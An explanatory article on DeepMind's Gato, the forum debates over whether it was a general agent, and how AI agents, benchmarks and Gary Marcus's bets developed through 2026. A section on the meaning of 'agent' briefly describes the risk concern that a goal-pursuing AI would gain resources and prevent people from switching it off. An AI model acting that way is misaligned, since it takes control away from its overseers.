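While the press covered the argument about scaling, people on AI safety forums debated whether Gato was a single general agent. One reader asked whether it would be fair to call it an AGI, if not a superintelligent one, since it got at least halfway to the expert's score on 450 of its 604 tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of AI progress, agreed, calling it "Sub-human-level AGI."

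Another reader defended that label in a post a few days later. They defined a sub-human AGI as a system that does a wide range of tasks only modestly worse than a typical person, and admitted that this stretched the term. They gave particular weight to the robot arm, where Gato matched the "expert" after ten episodes of fine-tuning. Gato is a doubtful case even by this definition, because it fell short of the average human on 28 of the 51 standard Atari games, it held poor conversations, and the robot "expert" it matched had never trained on the test shapes.

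On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the estimated arrival date of AGI moved to 2035, about ten years earlier than before Gato's announcement. Gato was probably only part of the reason, since OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM had both appeared the month before.

### A cloud drive with a script

A machine-learning researcher commented on that post that they were "thoroughly underwhelmed" and could not tell what the Gato paper was meant to demonstrate. Others had reacted the same way on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open-source research group, where one member called the result three years overdue.

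The researcher thought Gato clearly packed many learned policies into one set of weights but did nothing beyond that. On this view, Gato was no more of a generalist than a cloud drive that holds all the expert networks, with a short script that picks one to run. Training on text had merely added a poor language model to the drive.

This resembles Greene's comparison with a games console, but the researcher also proposed a test. Training Gato requires the experts first, so a fair test on a new task would compare Gato with the expert closest to that task, fine-tuned with all the computing power that would otherwise go into training and fine-tuning Gato. The researcher thought DeepMind's earlier block-stacking work had done roughly this, with broadly similar results, but did not know how the comparison would turn out elsewhere. DeepMind did not run it on the four held-out tasks.

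The saving would be modest if many people shared one Gato. It trained on 256 chips for four days, and at Google's public price of $2 per chip-hour that comes to

256 × 96 hours × $2 ≈ $49,000

which the owner pays once. The cost of fine-tuning recurs with every new task, and there the difference is large, because Gato has about a thousand times as many parameters as the network that DQN used for an Atari game. Another commenter suggested a way around this. Once a task became common enough to justify the expense, its users could distil the fine-tuned Gato into a small, cheap network.

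The researcher also claimed that the paper's transfer results were mostly or entirely negative. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* calls the same results "fascinating", because pretraining on everything beat starting from random weights on three of the four tasks. The researcher's case rests on the comparison with pretraining only on the task's own domain. Pretraining on everything added few gains over that, but "mostly negative" overstates the case.

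In a later comment, the researcher described a spectrum of options. At one end, an engineer fine-tunes a single closely related expert, and in the middle, the engineer pretrains one network on a group of similar tasks. Gato sits at the far end, where the network trains on everything, including tasks that probably won't help. The researcher expected the best choice to be somewhere in the middle, even for larger models.

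Sourbut also thought Gato was no more general than its experts, and in *Gato’s Generalisation* he guessed at how one network might come to work like a drive and a script. Each domain has its own kinds of input in its own order, so the early layers could learn to recognise the domain from the format alone and tag the sequence. Later layers could then handle each tagged domain more or less separately. To test this, he proposed training a very simple classifier to name the task from the activations of one layer at a time, and looking for a depth at which it suddenly succeeds. DeepMind's plot of Gato's activations shows that the network distinguishes tasks, but not whether it then processes them separately, and nobody outside DeepMind had the weights needed to check.

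### Where demonstrations come from

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. Gato was about what he had expected, and he would have been surprised to see much positive transfer in so small a network trained on so few tasks. He cared about the single network because he expected transfer to appear as it grew and trained on more tasks. A drive full of separate models can't improve in this way. He also thought they were partly talking past each other, because the researcher wanted to know whether an engineer would ever have a reason to use Gato, while Kokotajlo wanted to know what it implied about future systems.

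Gwern disputed the premise that anyone training a model like Gato already has the experts it imitates. Demonstrations can come from people, or from a search too slow to run during play, such as the exhaustive computation behind tables of solved chess endings. They can come from agents that their owners have deleted or won't share, so only the recordings are available. An expert may depend on information that exists only in a simulator, so it can't run on a real robot. Even random play can supply demonstrations if someone keeps only the rare successes.

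This is a strong reply for a future system, but it covers only part of Gato. It clearly fits the 46 BabyAI tasks, where the bot uses information that players lack, so no script could load it for a player who sees only what Gato sees. But DeepMind had trained most of its other control experts itself. The researcher answered that "RL policies" had been shorthand for all of Gato's sources, and that the control results were the ones people were excited about.

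Gwern also pointed out that hundreds of tasks now fitted into one plain network without the interference seen in earlier work. The researcher could accept this, because separate models on a cloud drive don't interfere with each other either. Without interference, Gato would only match the drive, and it would need transfer between tasks to do better. Gato played Atari games worse than the specialist did, which suggests that some interference remained.

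A third dispute concerned whether a network trained by imitation can surpass its teachers. A summary of the paper for non-technical readers had stated that scaling alone would not allow this. One commenter called that a common mistake and gave two ways an imitator can do better. It can avoid an expert's occasional random errors, and it can combine the strengths of several experts, such as one chess player's openings and another's endgames. Both are possible, but Gato offers little evidence for them, because most of the tasks on which it matched or beat the expert were in DM Lab, where the expert had never practised most of the levels.

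### When a generalist beat its specialists

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) later ran something close to the missing comparison. They started from UI-TARS, a seven-billion-parameter model that operates a computer using screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and had it learn five programs without human demonstrations of them. A language model generated practice tasks, the agent attempted them, and a separate model judged every step from the full series of screenshots. Reinforcement learning then made the correct steps more likely and the mistakes less likely.

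They trained agents in several ways. They trained a specialist for each program, and a single agent that practised on all five from the start. They also trained a fresh copy of UI-TARS to imitate 3,500 successful recordings from the specialists, then let it practise on all five programs. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Average |
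|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.0 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Five specialists, each on its own program | 37.7 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| One agent, practising on all five from the start | 36.2 | 39.7 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 30.6 |
| One agent, imitating the specialists | 30.4 | 37.2 | 18.4 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| The same agent after further practice on all five | 40.5 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |

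Gato's training ended at the equivalent of the fourth row, where the copy did worse than the specialists on every program. A user with a script for choosing the right specialist would have gotten better results. After joint practice, the single agent beat the specialists on every program, which Sun and colleagues attribute to common sense about software that carries over between programs.

The average margin is only 2.3 points, and the winning agent had a round of RL that the specialists did not. More practice might not have helped the specialists much, though, since their gains had levelled off after three rounds. All the agents did far worse than people, who succeeded on 74.5% of the tasks. The five programs share menus, windows and a mouse pointer, which puts this generalist in the middle of the spectrum, where the researcher expected the best results. It shows that one network can beat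 the bundle it came from when the tasks are related and the network then learns from its own attempts.

### Two meanings of "agent"

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that maps observations to actions, including a thermostat. DeepMind used the word in this sense when it described Gato as a "generalist policy". In debates about AI risk, an agent is a system that pursues goals, choosing actions for their expected outcomes and looking for another route when its usual one is blocked. Such a system is a particular worry because gaining resources and preventing people from switching it off would help with almost any goal. Sourbut warned readers not to confuse the two meanings and wrote that Gato was not an agent "in a strict sense".

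Gato plainly meets the RL definition. It is harder to tell whether it pursues goals, but it was trained only to copy. One commenter argued that a system with a goal works out what would help it reach that goal, then pursues that too. Gato only did what its training examples showed in similar situations. The commenter was therefore confident that a Gato trained on programming code and machine-learning papers would not start improving itself out of control. Another reader replied that such predictions always come true until the one time they don't, so people deserve no credit for making them. That is a fair point about track records, but it gives no reason to think Gato was the exception.

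One reply suggested that the network could have learned to work out consequences anyway, because a transformer that predicts tokens is in effect a model of whatever produced them. This argument fits systems trained to predict the whole sequence, but Gato's loss left out observations.

Gato's behaviour could still look purposeful, because most of the experts it imitated had been trained with RL to collect rewards. It scored 68% in Sokoban, where good play requires looking ahead because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Gato may have worked out where its moves would lead, or it may have recognised positions like those in the recordings. Distinguishing these explanations would take puzzles in which imitating the recordings fails, and DeepMind's experiments included none designed for this.

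While Gato runs, its weights stay fixed and only the tokens in its context change. The prompt and the first observations determine which task it performs. The researcher who made the cloud-drive comparison thought that a real AGI, even a weak one, would know how to fine-tune itself, whereas Gato needed a person to do it. The standard reply is that a model with fixed weights can still learn, since GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The objection holds for Gato because its context window is short, but it might not apply to a version with a much longer one.

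The commenter who doubted that Gato had goals also argued that a much larger Gato might become generally capable, but that most of its intelligence would come from the demonstrations. The commenter contrasted it with Dreamer, an RL agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Such an agent can discover behaviour that nobody has shown it, so more of its ability comes from the algorithm.

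### One network or many

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher, did not think that putting many tasks into one network was much evidence of when dangerous systems would arrive. He expected separate networks for separate jobs, each using the others as tools, to be far more useful economically.

He qualified this by saying that, for any given task, a single network trained end to end does better than a system assembled from parts if it has enough data, computing power and network capacity. With less, the assembled system usually does better, and harder tasks require more. At any time, then, assembled systems would handle the hardest tasks within reach. Single networks would later take over these tasks, while people built new assemblies for still harder ones.

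Shah would have been interested in an ability that no specialised system had, such as a robot carrying out an instruction drawn as an arrow on a picture, but he saw nothing like this in Gato. A reader later asked whether he had changed his mind after researchers trained single models on both speech and text. At small sizes, the two kinds of data interfered with each other, and the joint model did worse than two separate models, each trained on the same amount of its own kind of data. Above a certain size, the joint model did better. Shah replied that he had always thought such gains were possible and likely to grow with scale, but that Gato did not show much of them.

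Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of technology, developed a version of the modular view in 2019 that he called "comprehensive AI services". He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded job, including building new services, with no need for a single agent to run them all. One reader thought Gato's weak transfer made this future slightly more likely and that it would be safer, but still considered a single general system much more probable.

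Gwern read the same results as strong evidence for single systems, because the old problems with learning many tasks had largely vanished in a network that was tiny by the standards of language models. He also argued that most jobs are too small to justify the cost of building a specialist, while a general agent that learns quickly could do them all. The reader had also worried that a network would forget old tasks when it learned new ones, and so would need complete retraining each time. Gwern proposed mixing the old recordings into the new training, since storing them costs almost nothing. This is not always enough, as GEA's decline on Atari during its RL stage showed.

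Agents in 2026 combine the two designs. A single large pretrained model handles most of the work with language, images, code and computer programs, as gwern expected. It also uses search engines, code interpreters and other software, and on long jobs it often hands parts of the work to other agents. These are usually copies of the same model or of another general one, not specialists in Shah's sense. Robots are closer to Shah's forecast, since many use a fast network for movement and a slower one for planning. Software agents that make a plan, check the result and try another way after a failure are also much closer than Gato was to the kind of agent that worries safety researchers.

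### Safety in the paper and inside DeepMind

Reed and colleagues discussed safety in general terms. They warned that people may see a system with a body as human-like and trust it even when it is malfunctioning, and that criminals could exploit it. Transfer could also cause harm if a network carried a behaviour, such as fighting in an arcade game, into the wrong setting. To address their worry about AGI in many bodies, they recommended research on how systems can learn people's preferences and represent their own uncertainty. They also suggested extending methods for aligning language models to generalist agents, but acknowledged that even well-designed systems could do unforeseen damage.

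DeepMind hoped a generalist would transfer skills between domains, but the same ability could carry fighting learned in an arcade game into the wrong setting. Gato showed little transfer between distant domains, so the danger was slight, though it would grow as transfer improved. The recommendations about preferences make most sense for a system that pursues goals, yet the discussion did not address whether Gato was one.

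A generalist agent is also hard to fit into existing law. American agencies mostly regulate AI by sector. The Food and Drug Administration proposed rules for medical software in 2019, and two other federal bodies issued guidance on hiring software in the month Gato was announced. Forum readers pointed out that it was unclear which agency would be responsible for a system that worked in many sectors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, wanted the European Union to define general AI systems in its AI Act and give their developers specific duties. The Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models.

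A reader noticed that the paper's acknowledgements did not mention DeepMind's safety team and asked what part the team had played in reviewing the work. Shah answered that he didn't think it had played any particular role, but that he might not know of everything his colleagues did. The reader thought the team could have helped write the safety section or decide whether to publish the weights. Shah replied that DeepMind seldom released weights or code anyway, because its software differed so much from what outsiders use.

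He also thought that writing safety sections for every paper that might be a step towards AGI would be a poor use of the team's time. He preferred general safety research and general publication policies, although the team would gladly have talked to Gato's developers if they had asked. He thought that Gato posed no particular risk of catastrophe, but that the team's involvement would be important if DeepMind were building a system that did pose one. This approach depends on someone at the company recognising such a system in time.

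## The scaling claim against the record to 2026

Later events can test parts of the claim de Freitas made in May 2022. He thought that scaling up known methods would produce general agents, that the problems on his list were the ones worth solving, and that symbolic machinery was unnecessary. He has since left DeepMind, and the systems that now come closest to what he predicted were not developed from Gato.

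Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, expected in 2022 that a scaled-up "Gato2" would be able to control robots, write code, chat, generate images, fill in web forms and play games. In a later note, gwern says it never appeared because the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, led Google to merge DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and assign the combined group to build a rival language model, Gemini. Gwern is an outsider and cites no source, but this would explain the silence after Hassabis said that DeepMind was scaling Gato up.

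### How today's agents are made

Developers first pretrain a transformer to predict enormous amounts of text, usually with images as well, and then train it with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

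The finished model works in a loop much like Gato's. It writes a command, ordinary software runs it, the output joins the sequence as new tokens, and the model generates its next action.

| | Gato (2022) | Language-model agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One transformer | One transformer |
| Inputs and outputs | One sequence of tokens and image patches | One sequence of tokens and image patches |
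| Starting point | Random weights | A model pretrained on text and images |
| Source of its skills | Recordings of an expert for each task | Human writing, then RL on its own attempts |
| Actions | Numbers whose meaning depends on the body | Mostly text, including commands to other software |
| Context | 1,024 tokens | Hundreds of thousands of tokens or more |

The features Gato shares with these systems are ones DeepMind borrowed from language modelling. DeepMind's own contribution, training from scratch on the behaviour of simulated experts, did not become standard practice. Imitation remains common in robotics, but the recordings mostly come from people operating real robots.

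The change in training data matters most. Gato needed an expert to copy for each control task, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to check the result, and checking a program or a proof is often far easier than writing one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the release in 2024 of the first reasoning models, which are trained with RL to write out long solutions before answering. It also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

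### What the agents can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. METR (2026) has clarified that the time horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

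*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours. The older rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year (2^(12/7)), and the newer rate by about 10 (2^(12/3.6)).

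The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

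The pace has surprised professional forecasters. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median guess of 24 hours for the end of the year. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called that forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. METR has since moved to harder tasks, so the 27-hour figure is not a conclusive test of the January guess.

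The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the professional still did better on most projects.

Progress in mathematics is easier to verify. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that the translation took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of the main community library of formal mathematics. By November, Fable 5.2 had done it in 30 hours. The proof was already known, but Anthropic says AI has also produced new mathematics in recent work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem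 about prime numbers.

Models have done less well on tasks without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving, since METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

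A similar gap appears in ordinary office work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports calculations by the author Ramez Naam from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score.

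These systems are useful general-purpose agents, as Reed and colleagues predicted. But they did not come from the Gato paper's "same basic approach", and most operate computers rather than robots.

### How much came from size

A dispute between two laboratories in late 2026 produced unusually direct evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing AI models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that this loss misses much of what makes models capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI models, where a lower loss and a higher capability index are better.

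| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining did help. But the reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anyone in 2022 who expected gains to come only from larger pretraining runs would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4.5 would outscore o3.

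Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much of the progress in models with public weights came from sources other than better pretraining. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. The other half isn't all due to model size, because better data and training methods also lower the loss.

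Kaplan goes further and credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best available. But that limit is high by Gato's standards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which for Gato comes to

6 × 1.18 billion × 524 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10^21 operations

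so the limit is about 27,000 times what DeepMind spent on Gato. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Algorithms and computing power are hard to separate, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, and some algorithms may help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that in that case algorithmic progress would slow if training runs stopped growing, but notes that METR does not expect such a bottleneck.

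In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) observed that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, along with much more reinforcement learning, had produced somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

Whether "known methods made larger" is a fair description depends on what counts as a new method. Transformers, reinforcement learning and prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning all existed in May 2022, and DeepMind had trained most of Gato's experts with reinforcement learning. Within about four years, laboratories had combined and enlarged these methods into agents that do days of skilled work, which is the best argument for de Freitas today. But the combination took a good deal of research, and de Freitas had not described it.

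### The items on the list

Most of the problems de Freitas named turned out to matter. Efficiency is the clearest case, if Kaplan is right about algorithms. Faster output became more valuable than Gato gave reason to expect, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Reinforcement learning covers both "INNOVATIVE DATA" and "on/offline", because the model produces its own training data by attempting problems.

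Memory improved mainly through longer context windows, but agents still need outside help on long jobs. In the first attempts at the Fermat proof, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together well, a problem de Freitas expected "smarter memory" to solve. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that solved the problem with a database of which theorems depend on which others, so that an agent can see what to prove next.

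De Freitas counted safety among the problems whose solution would deliver AGI, but it does not fit with the others, because developers built capable agents without solving it. In December 2026, Kaplan still cited uncertainty about alignment as a reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight. Safety research may determine whether people can use capable agents well.

The list omits two things that proved important, or includes them only on a generous reading. One is letting a model use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. The other is letting it use existing software, which bears directly on the dispute about symbols.

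### Whether anyone needed symbolic machinery

In 2022 Marcus said that de Freitas's confidence in networks' ability to handle symbols missed "both history and reality", and he offered the red and blue cubes as proof. That evidence no longer holds, because a network has since written a proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems, one token at a time, combining familiar parts in new ways on an enormous scale. It needed no separate built-in symbolic reasoner, though people occasionally gave it high-level instructions, such as which major theorem to finish soon.

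Lean is symbolic machinery, though, and an unusually pure example, because people wrote its rules and it applies them the same way to any input. Anthropic reports that writing Lean also seems to help Claude prove new results, because the model uses partial proofs to check its guesses. Code interpreters and test programs serve a similar purpose in software work, during and after training. Progress was fastest where an exact checker was available and slowest where there was none. Marcus could reasonably argue that a network proposing answers and a symbolic system checking them form the kind of hybrid he had recommended.

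The answer therefore depends on where the symbols have to be. Networks now use symbols as tools, as de Freitas expected. Marcus wanted symbolic operations inside the system itself, but developers did not need to add them to the network. Comparing the same model's proofs with and without access to Lean while it works could help to decide between the two views.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, assigned probabilities to these distinctions in 2022. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3, and a 66% chance that it would do so without a paradigm shift based on the neurosymbolic systems Marcus favoured, which join neural networks to explicit symbolic reasoning. He gave a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift at all, beyond necessities such as sensors and longer context windows. Events so far favour the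 first two forecasts, and the third depends on whether the reasoning models of 2024 count as a paradigm shift.

### What Marcus said later

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in February, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed. His example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. It had 15 times the computing power of its predecessor but still invented an earthquake in Montana. Marcus quoted de Freitas's thread to illustrate the idea that more data and chips would be enough, but he cut the quotation off with "[etc]" before it reached memory, modalities and data, so the claim he argued against was narrower than the one de Freitas had written.

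The essay holds up best on reasoning models. Marcus noticed that their developers all showcased results in mathematics and coding, and attributed this to the supply of verified data in those fields. He doubted that the method would work as well in the open-ended world, and METR's results of November 2026 show the same divide. He was much less accurate about the pace of progress. When the longest time horizon was about an hour, he saw only "mild improvements" and expected a major correction, possibly soon.

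Marcus returned to the subject in late 2025, after NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he took the doubts that prominent researchers had voiced at the conference as vindication. Those researchers included Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* de Freitas had endorsed. Marcus also cited surveys in which most companies saw little return from generative AI, and called for neurosymbolic AI, world models and research on causality. He did not cite coding tools or proof checkers as vindication in either essay, although they support his case better than the business surveys do.

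Marcus also made a correct forecast. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Almost a year after that date, people still outdid models on METR's judgement tasks.

### The bet on 2029

Marcus had offered Musk an earlier bet at the end of May 2022, about two weeks after he answered de Freitas. Musk had said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in that year and staked $100,000 in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if AI did at least three, and in 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do them. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Others joined and the total reached $500,000, but a week after the offer Musk had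 not replied.

Two of the tests concern stories. The system must watch a film and explain its characters, conflicts and motives, and it must reliably answer questions about a novel, going beyond the literal text. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, which is 127 times Gato's context window but now fits into that of a leading model. The letter includes no pass mark, so the result would depend on the judges. Current models are probably close on novels. Their performance on films is harder to judge, because the system has to combine pictures, speech and timing over two hours.

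AI is furthest from passing the cooking test, which requires it to cook competently in any kitchen. Robots can pick up unfamiliar objects and follow simple instructions, but cooking a meal in a strange kitchen takes many such steps in a row, with heat, liquids and sharp tools. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but that is still far short of cooking a meal.

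The programming test requires a system to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without merely joining existing libraries together. Length isn't a problem, since the Fermat proof is about 1,300 times that long. The proof is also free of logical errors, but only because Lean rejects any faulty step, and ordinary software has no equivalent check. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have carried out, though a migration starts from a working program that shows what the new one should do. Few human programmers meet the "reliably bug-free" standard.

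The last test is to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Marcus's prediction has very nearly failed here. AI has formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was among the hardest to choose and had been expected to take years. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the community project to formalise the theorem, called the result a big step towards formalising the modern literature automatically. One success does not show that a model could formalise every proof, and Anthropic acknowledges that the community library would not yet accept the code in its current form. But agents running on three ordinary consumer subscriptions also formalised a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days.

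By this count, AI has nearly passed one test and has a fair claim to two more, the novel and the code, with three years left. The requirement of a single system should not change the count in Marcus's favor, since the model behind the Fermat proof was general-purpose.

A second bet may be settled sooner. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, and Marcus loses if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. They dropped the kitchen task and all other physical tasks, and added writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

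They also made the proof test easier after a mathematician raised concerns. It now covers 20 papers that rely on theorems already in formal libraries, and the system has to get all 20 right. The terms allow about $1 million of computing per task. The Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens, which would cost $240,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, not counting the tokens the agents read. Marcus seems safest on the literary tasks, because no program can check whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.
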